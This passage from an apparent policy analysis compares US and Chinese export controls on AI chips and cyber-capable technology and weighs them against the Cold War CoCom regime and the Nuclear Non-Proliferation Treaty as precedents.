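American and Chinese officials both give security reasons for their controls. Under President Biden, National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan described the chip controls as a high fence around a small yard, meaning strict limits on a few technologies with military uses while ordinary trade continued. The Trump administration has cited foreign military intelligence and the training of advanced models in China. China's Ministry of Commerce presents its draft catalogue as protection against AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure. The Chinese government also opposes barriers to other countries' AI development. Its Global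 AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 criticises technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, terms that Chinese officials would apply to the American chip rules.

Each government's rules contain evidence for both readings:

| Reading | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | The licence exception for hacking tools does not apply if the exporter expects unauthorised use | The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code |
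| Advantage | The government eased sales of the H200 to China but kept newer chips out | The ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced |

A third use of controls is as leverage over a government's own companies. In October, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited past limits on encryption exports as a precedent, though the government dropped most of them.

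A government can have both motives, because one that fears its rivals will see its own lead as security. The Cold War controls on trade with the Soviet bloc combined both motives from the start. In 1949 the United States set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which came to include most of its NATO allies and Japan. Its members met in Paris to agree on lists of technologies to withhold, and it lasted until 1994.

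*Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for today's controls on China, finds that CoCom had a mixed record. In 1978 the official who ran the Pentagon's export controls estimated that limits on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Even two years is much longer than the four to seven months by which open-weight models now trail closed ones in cyber skills. But the Soviet Union obtained a great deal of technology through smuggling, espionage and purchases in third countries. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold it advanced milling machines, and in 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers.

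The study argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not make good use of the technology it obtained. Chinese companies can use such technology well, so the same controls would probably achieve less against China. CoCom's lists tended to grow. American officials moved from restricting products to restricting the knowledge needed to make them, and a Pentagon-commissioned report even proposed controlling ordinary commercial computers because using them would prepare Soviet society for advanced technology. Longer lists were harder to enforce and gave allies more reason to resent them, especially when Washington punished foreign companies directly.

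CoCom's members helped to write its lists, but in June 2026 allied companies learned of the order when the models stopped working. The order is therefore a poor precedent for controls that need other countries' help, such as those on chips and hosting.

States have accepted unequal arms controls before, usually in return for something. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries kept their nuclear weapons but agreed to pursue disarmament and help other members with peaceful nuclear technology. The closest equivalent for offensive AI would be guaranteed access to defensive tools for countries that enforce the same controls. The United States could offer this without giving up its own offensive programme, but after June its allies would probably want the guarantee in writing.
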